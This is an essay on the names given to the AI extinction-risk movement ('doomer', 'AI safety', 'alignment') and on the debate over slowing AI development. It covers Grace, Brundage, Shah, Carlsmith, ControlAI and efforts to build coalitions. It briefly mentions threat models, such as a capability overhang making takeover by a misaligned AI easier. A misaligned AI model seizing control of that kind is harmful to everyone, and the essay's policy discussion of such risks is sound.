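Landau-Taylor writes that the coalition called itself "AI safety", lost that name to people with smaller worries, rebranded as "AI alignment" and lost that name too. The rebranding claim seemed wrong to a LessWrong commenter, and MIRI's 2014 drafts support the commenter. Landau-Taylor's conclusion holds despite this mistake, because the movement still has no agreed name.

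LessWrong users mostly argued about the essay's strategy and forecasts, and paid little attention to the word "doomer". The user who shared it strongly disagreed with many parts but called it the best sociological account of the movement's last decade that they had seen. Another found it very poor, partly because Landau-Taylor wrote as if there were a single doomer movement. One reader couldn't bring themselves to read it properly because of its politics, not its vocabulary. Ruby had worried that people who felt ridiculed wouldn't have a healthy discussion. In this case they had a long and fairly serious one, although LessWrong probably makes that easier than most places do.

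The complaint about a single movement has some merit. Landau-Taylor describes the coalition as trying to slow or halt AI research, and lists Pause AI, a campaign group, alongside several policy organisations. A commenter replied that most such policy organisations weren't working towards a pause, and more often aimed to make AI development more transparent, direct money to safety research and prepare for international agreements. The word "doomer" may not have caused Landau-Taylor's mistake, but it's an easy one to make when the same word is used for both a fear and a policy.

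### People who call themselves doomers

Liron Shapira, an investor and entrepreneur who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, openly calls himself a doomer. His *How an AI Doomer Sees The World* discusses the definition of doom and the difference between AI that goes rogue and people who misuse AI. Shapira's p(doom) is 50%, which is lower than most people would expect from the host of a show with "doom" in its name. Based on that figure, Bensinger would call him AGI-alarmed.

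Shapira's reasons have more to do with alarming people than with the merits of the word. The stated mission of his podcast, *Doom Debates*, is to raise mainstream awareness of imminent extinction from AGI and to make high-quality debate about it possible. On another podcast, he said that "fearmongering gets a bad rap". If the danger is real and close, a frightening name could help, and a soothing one could mislead people. A memorable name also helps a podcast.

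The name "doomer" has a drawback even on Shapira's own show, where one episode is titled "DOOMER vs. BUILDER". He has built companies himself, but a listener who saw only the title would think a doomer is someone who doesn't build things.

Borretti (2026), in *The Education of a Doomer*, adopts the word after a change of mind. Borretti had been generally optimistic and excited about AI but became extremely concerned, and explains one at a time why old beliefs on subjects such as economics and alignment changed. Ruby feared the label would discourage this kind of thinking, but Borretti's example doesn't refute that, because Ruby was worried about what happens after someone takes on the identity. A better test would be whether self-described doomers later lower their estimates as readily as other people do, and nobody seems to have checked.

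It is also unclear how many people accept the label. In the LessWrong thread about names for the other side, one commenter wrote that people who expect AI to go wrong by default accept "doomer" in a way their opponents would never accept "denier". Ruby had the opposite impression. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to a set of interviews in MIT Technology Review, is closer to Ruby's impression and says that many of these people would be more likely to call themselves advocates for AI safety.

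### "Boomer or doomer"

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that people often asked him, "Are you a boomer or a doomer?" He thought most people, including senior decision-makers, assumed everyone must be either for AI or against it and missed a split within the self-described AI safety community. He divided that community into Camp A, which wants to race to superintelligence safely, and Camp B, which opposes the race. Members of Camp A usually favor racing because they think somebody will build superintelligence anyway and their own company or country should get there first.

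Both camps had signed the 2023 statement about extinction. Tegmark invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and none did. His division is more useful than "doomer" for predicting what someone will do, because it sorts people by the policies they support. It is less suited to someone like Tom, who is terrified of superintelligence but thinks a ban would make things worse.

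An EA Forum user who shared Tegmark's post concluded, with dismay, that most of EA was in Camp A. Another user replied with the results of a forum poll with 39 votes. In it, 13% were for never building AGI, 26% for pausing now, 21% for pausing after some particular event, 31% for other regulation and 5% for speeding AI up in a safe American laboratory. The first user objected that these voters didn't control EA's money or influence. The poll can't resolve whether they did, but it does show disagreements that a question about boomers and doomers would hide.

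By 2026 the word had become more of an insult in Silicon Valley. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who conducts long off-the-record interviews with AI researchers, told Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast that accelerationists had made "doomer" almost a slur against people who want to slow or regulate AI. The episode's summary calls it Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. Sun was particularly worried about careers, because few people have the skills to build advanced AI. If caution looks low-status, impressionable young researchers who would otherwise have worked on safety may choose to make AI more capable. She thought technical safety research had suffered less, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton had raised the alarm.

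Sun's evidence comes from conversations that others can't check, and she doesn't say how many researchers changed their plans. Still, she spends much of her time among the people she describes. She also said that "doomer" had been an extremely effective insult in Washington. Someone trying to get a bill through Congress probably can't turn the label into publicity the way a podcaster can.

*The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said much the same about the idea that AGI was imminent. But predicting that AGI will arrive soon is different from predicting that it will be dangerous, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in the same piece that the worry "isn't about imminence". Someone who expects AI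 to kill everyone in 2050 had no reason to change their mind because of one weak product launch. The launch was also a poor guide to the speed of progress, since OpenAI has since built much stronger models.

Pinker's dispute with Alexander in autumn 2026 was partly about whether criticism of "doomers" is criticism of people. On 20 September Alexander challenged him to a public debate, writing that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that formal debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He accepted that the dangers of AI were real but thought "doomerism" might be counterproductive. He denied ever calling Alexander names. He still thought most "doomer scenarios" were preposterous, but wrote that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person.

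As a general rule, it's hard to dispute that criticizing a view is different from criticizing the people who hold it, but "doomer" blurs the distinction because it is a noun for a person. Alexander had other grounds for taking the criticism personally. He accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that people feared AI because they were male, or that nobody could trust them because of their unconventional lifestyles. Pinker said the accusation puzzled him. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", but began with Pinker's arguments. Pinker had objected that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level.

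In his long reply in November, Pinker promised to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". He and Alexander may be closer on policy than this suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, Robbins (2026) has them agreeing that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it. But Robbins also says Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research fails.

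Pinker also contrasts "safety" with the fear of extinction, but Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, uses "AI safety" to mean concern about extinction, as the EA Forum does.

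## Slowing AI and the fear of seeming anti-technology

In April 2022, a LessWrong user called lc asked why people who expected AI to kill everyone made so little effort to delay it. lc compared the problem to Israel's policy on Iranian nuclear weapons. Israel builds missile defences, but it also presses for sanctions, sabotages facilities and encourages scientists to defect, because every day without an Iranian bomb is valuable. lc argued that anyone pessimistic about alignment should likewise have been trying to persuade researchers at the leading AI companies to stop, but had learned informally that this kind of thinking was "quasi-taboo".

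Some readers denied that the subject was taboo. One, who had been discussing the idea with people for five years, said that an idea isn't taboo just because people disagree with it or don't take it seriously enough. lc conceded that the word was too strong and that they had met "a lot of weird resistance" instead. But another reader said the subject did feel taboo, though they found it hard to explain how. It reminded them of a shop clerk asking why they were buying so many canned goods early in the Covid pandemic. A third felt no inhibition and was surprised that anyone did.

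A few commenters can't show what a whole community felt, but one gave a reason for staying silent that had nothing to do with taboo. Governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though nearly all climate scientists agree about the danger. With AI, the commenter thought, it was as if the only recognised climate experts worked for oil companies, so the movement had to win over people in the industry and not call for bans yet. The commenter had since changed their mind, partly because they now expected AGI around 2030 instead of 2040.

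That was a decision about tactics, and it doesn't show that people kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites (people hostile to technology, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s). One reader of lc's post did use the word, saying they hadn't realised that LessWrong's position was one of "AI Luddites" but guessed that it made sense.

### Grace on Luddism and "defection"

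Grace (2022) made both claims that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, listing them as separate possible motives. She agreed with lc that there seemed to have been a quasi-taboo, but thought the taboo itself needed explaining. She also thought people who were deeply grateful for technology could find it painful to be "superficially on the side of Luddism".

The other motives on her list have little to do with appearances. Some people hoped that safe AI would arrive in time to save their own generation from dying. Some found making minds out of mathematics too interesting to oppose, or disliked getting in the way of other people's work. Others heard "slow down AGI", thought of sabotage or terrorism, and dropped the subject. Grace also suspected that people tended to treat any temporary delay as no delay at all. She drew the list from conversations and her own impressions, so it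 can't show how common any of these motives was.

Grace answered the worry about Luddism by pointing out that some technologies are better than others, so someone who loves technology should want the good ones and do without the bad ones. A technology that is highly likely to destroy the world is about as bad as a technology can be. Grace thought that refusing AGI because of this belief, while still welcoming everything else, was "about as luddite as refusing to have radioactive toothpaste".

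The argument works, but it depends heavily on the words "highly likely". Radioactive toothpaste is easy to refuse because ordinary toothpaste cleans teeth without the harm. Someone who puts the risk from AGI at 5% thinks AGI will probably go well and may cure diseases that nothing else can. For that person, AGI is more like an experimental drug with a one in twenty chance of killing everybody, including people who never took it. That risk is an excellent reason to insist on trials first, but it doesn't make the drug worthless. At lower estimates of the risk, the argument therefore supports delay better than permanent refusal. This doesn't undermine Grace's proposal, because her idea of slowing AI included halting some kinds of work until people could be confident the work was safe.

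The argument also shows only that wanting to slow AI is consistent with liking technology. Critics can still say "Luddite", and the argument is no help against "decel", a hostile label short for "decelerationist", because that label is literally true of people who want AI slowed, even if they are enthusiastic about vaccines or nuclear power.

Grace also denied that holding back a technology would be radical, and listed valuable technologies that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely tried to genetically modify humans, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid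 it. These cases are good evidence that restraint is possible, but much weaker evidence that people restrain the right things, since the vaccine ban looks like a terrible mistake.

Many people in the movement also had friends at AI companies, and some saw campaigning for slower progress as "defecting" against them. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expected regulation to fail because everyone likes scientific progress, jobs and cures. He thought pushing for it would also make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

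Grace replied that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, and that many of them already took the risk seriously. In her survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance of AI destroying humanity. She argued that nobody has a moral right to endanger everyone else, so calling a slowdown "defection" wrongly made the ordinary moral position look like the bad one. She thought people who feared how the companies would react should say "we might get punished" instead.

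This addresses the guilt but not Byrnes's forecast, since punishment was what he expected. Accelerationists' later success in making "doomer" an insult suggests that he was at least partly right. Grace answered the forecast better by arguing that people outside the AI safety community also have a stake in survival and could do the campaigning themselves. She also modelled AI development as a game and found that, when the danger is great enough, racing may be a mistake even for a purely self-interested player.

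### What critics said about slowing down

A LessWrong reviewer later ranked Grace's essay among the most important posts of 2022, but had misgivings about what came after it. The reviewer thought technological progress was the main reason for humanity's success, so anyone who wants to stop a technology should need a very strong argument. Most of the arguments winning support for slowing AI didn't meet that standard. They were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional romance, and the reviewer thought anyone who accepted them would have to oppose a huge share of other technology too. The reviewer felt tempted to ally with people who made these arguments, and thought such alliances were probably a good idea, but found it hard to be in one without starting to confuse the alliance's beliefs with one's own.

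This is a more serious version of the Luddism worry. Grace's toothpaste argument is a defense against that charge for someone who opposes AGI because it might kill everyone, but not for a campaign that wins by telling people AI will take their jobs, since looms and tractors also took jobs.

Rohin Shah, whose newsletter had helped to spread the word "alignment", thought slowing AI could make the danger worse. If companies stop training larger models while chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, unused capacity builds up, and whoever resumes training can make a sudden jump in capability. That would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. One of Grace's options, restricting the supply of computing power, would prevent some of this build-up, but improvements in algorithms would still accumulate.

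Shah also expected restrictions to fall mostly on the more careful companies. A frightened public might demand limits on companies that say they are building AGI, which are the ones with AGI safety teams. A company that dismissed the idea of AGI and said it was just making powerful tools could escape the limits. If so, whether a law worked could depend on the name it used for the dangerous technology.

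Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI, complained that Grace had grouped very different things together. He defined slowing AI as reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys the systems. He said that moving researchers into safety work, sharing good practice and raising the alarm may all be worthwhile, but don't obviously slow AI in this sense. Many such efforts, he added, were already under way. One reader replied that holding back deployment would cut companies' income and so slow their research. Brundage answered that progress had long depended more on other things, such as general improvements in chips, though he thought this might be changing.

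Grace had partly anticipated the complaint. She knew that people worked on versions of slowing AI under other names, such as "differential progress", which means advancing safer technologies before more dangerous ones. It bothered her that they were uncomfortable saying "slow down AI" directly. Critch had similarly complained that "AI safety" was a euphemism for preventing extinction. "Slow down AI" is more honest, but Brundage was right that it's too vague for anyone to know which policy the speaker wants.

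### After 2022

People didn't stay quiet about slowing AI. LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI* page lists dozens of posts, most of them later than Grace's. One from April 2023 reports a survey in which 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause in AI development. In July 2025 the forum user GideonF called Grace's essay "seminal" and wrote that slowing AI had become far more popular in the community since its publication. GideonF counted anything slower than the default path as slowing, including companies' voluntary safety policies, so some of this popularity may come from the vagueness that Brundage disliked.

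The EA Forum poll that followed Tegmark's post about two camps supports the same conclusion. In it, 60% of the votes went to never building AGI, pausing now or pausing later. But that is only about 23 people, and they chose to take part. The user who had accused EA of backing the race pointed out that the voters included no large donors, nobody representing the main EA organisations, and only one of the forum's 25 highest-rated users.

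Alfour (2026) argued in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that the old reluctance survived in a more respectable form. Gabriel Alfour created the lobbying plan of ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs politicians about extinction. He complained that most AI policy organisations worried about their respectability and about the Overton window, the range of ideas considered politically acceptable. Experts had told ControlAI that it couldn't talk to politicians about extinction or superintelligence, and some had recommended "current issues" instead. ControlAI ignored this advice. In a little over a year it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. Alfour found that persuading people was the easiest step and getting their attention was the hard part.

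A commenter on Alfour's post counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. In the same month, 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots, so the commenter thought the 35 signatures might show little more than a general dislike of AI. The commenter looked up five of the MPs and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Another reader thought a politician might sign a vague statement after one briefing, but would need much more persuading to pass a law that stopped companies from making money.

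Alfour replied that the post was about the experts' prediction, and that the prediction was wrong. The evidence favours him on that narrow point, because politicians plainly could hear about extinction. It is less clear whether they will act on it. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a favourable assessment on the EA Forum, later counted 125 signatories after sixteen months, with a team of roughly three full-time policy advisers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prevent the development of superintelligence, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in July 2026 that politicians in London increasingly thought it should be.

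The statement praises specialised AI for advancing science and medicine, warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It makes Grace's distinction between good and bad technologies without mentioning slowing down, in language that a cautious politician can sign.

People also held back for reasons other than appearances. One of Alfour's readers found the arguments for doom quite solid but had a concern that a better slogan wouldn't address. They expected that stopping AGI would require control over hardware, software and possibly people's privacy, and they trusted governments less and less.

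Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes such costs seriously. He calls the subject "capability restraint", which is more exact than "slowing AI" and close to Brundage's definition. He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that anyone who admits humanity might need more time to survive, but opposes any restraint, in effect has a plan to die. He wants governments and companies at least to "build the brakes", so that they can slow down if the evidence gets worse.

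He also develops Grace's point about races with an example of two rival countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and if the rival does, it's 60%. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10% and the two sides end up with a future somewhere between the ones each would have chosen. When the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too, but when the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. If extinction is given a value of zero, rushing is then the better choice only when the compromise is worth less than about 56% as much as winning. In a true arms race, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but in this example each side may do best by copying the other. Assuming that the rival will never slow down can therefore make the race happen.

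Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter, because a leader who sees no danger will race anyway, and an international system strong enough to stop everyone could give a few people too much power or help authoritarian governments. He also disagrees that the movement should abandon technical safety work to campaign for restraint.

### Allies who dislike AI for other reasons

By 2026 the AI safety movement had a large potential audience that had never worried about being called Luddites. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC poll in which American voters viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than the immigration agency ICE. Voters' objections were mostly about jobs, surveillance, data centres and children. In another poll, extinction came last among the public's concerns. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco that March drew at most a couple of hundred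 people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that town halls about data centres, by contrast, had to move outdoors to fit everyone.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) had already argued that talking directly about extinction wouldn't build the necessary public movement. It is about a different audience from Alfour's, which explains the apparent contradiction between them. A lawmaker may well sign a statement about extinction after half an hour with an adviser. Getting thousands of people to give up an evening is harder, and a building site next to their children's school is more likely to persuade them than a warning about extinction.

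Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the AI safety movement should not try to build a popular campaign. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he predicted that general hostility to technology and big companies would take over any such campaign. Useful safety policies change as the technology does, and a crowd that has gathered around one demand can't easily switch to another. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would already have been out of date. Leicht also thought that a movement funded by safety donors would make real public concern look manufactured. In his view, grassroots opposition had helped persuade 99 senators to reject a ban on state AI laws, and politicians could have dismissed that opposition more easily if they had been able to trace it to a funded campaign. He preferred narrow groups that speak for particular people,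 such as artists or workers.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that this was "anti-politics". McCoy argued that Congress will pass something about AI, that whoever has organised will shape it, and that legislators will ignore the safety community's concerns if it stays out. Leicht feared that a broad coalition would drop the issue of extinction, but on McCoy's account a law is unlikely to address extinction without such a coalition.

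*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 EA Forum post, argued for working with unions, churches and people who object to a tiny elite controlling AI. A group in Pittsburgh had already brought in two unions with about 1,000 members each. The post also argued that correcting people's worries about data centres did AI safety more harm than good, because it sounded like experts telling the public that it was stupid. It proposed taking the underlying complaint seriously while still correcting misconceptions. But the LessWrong reviewer's warning applies here, because a campaigner who needs public support has a reason to put off the correction.

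Before ControlAI concentrated on extinction, it ran a campaign against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). A critic discussing *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* called the campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and defended its claims about fraud and fake pornography. Deepfakes do hurt people, so a campaign against them can be honest, but it becomes dishonest if the campaigners exaggerate the harm because they are really worried about something else.

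Grace's essay partly supports a broad alliance, because she thought that even badly aimed regulation and public dislike would tend to slow AI. But she also hoped that specialised AI would keep improving medicine while people held back the dangerous kind, and neighbours who block a data centre have no reason to distinguish between the two.
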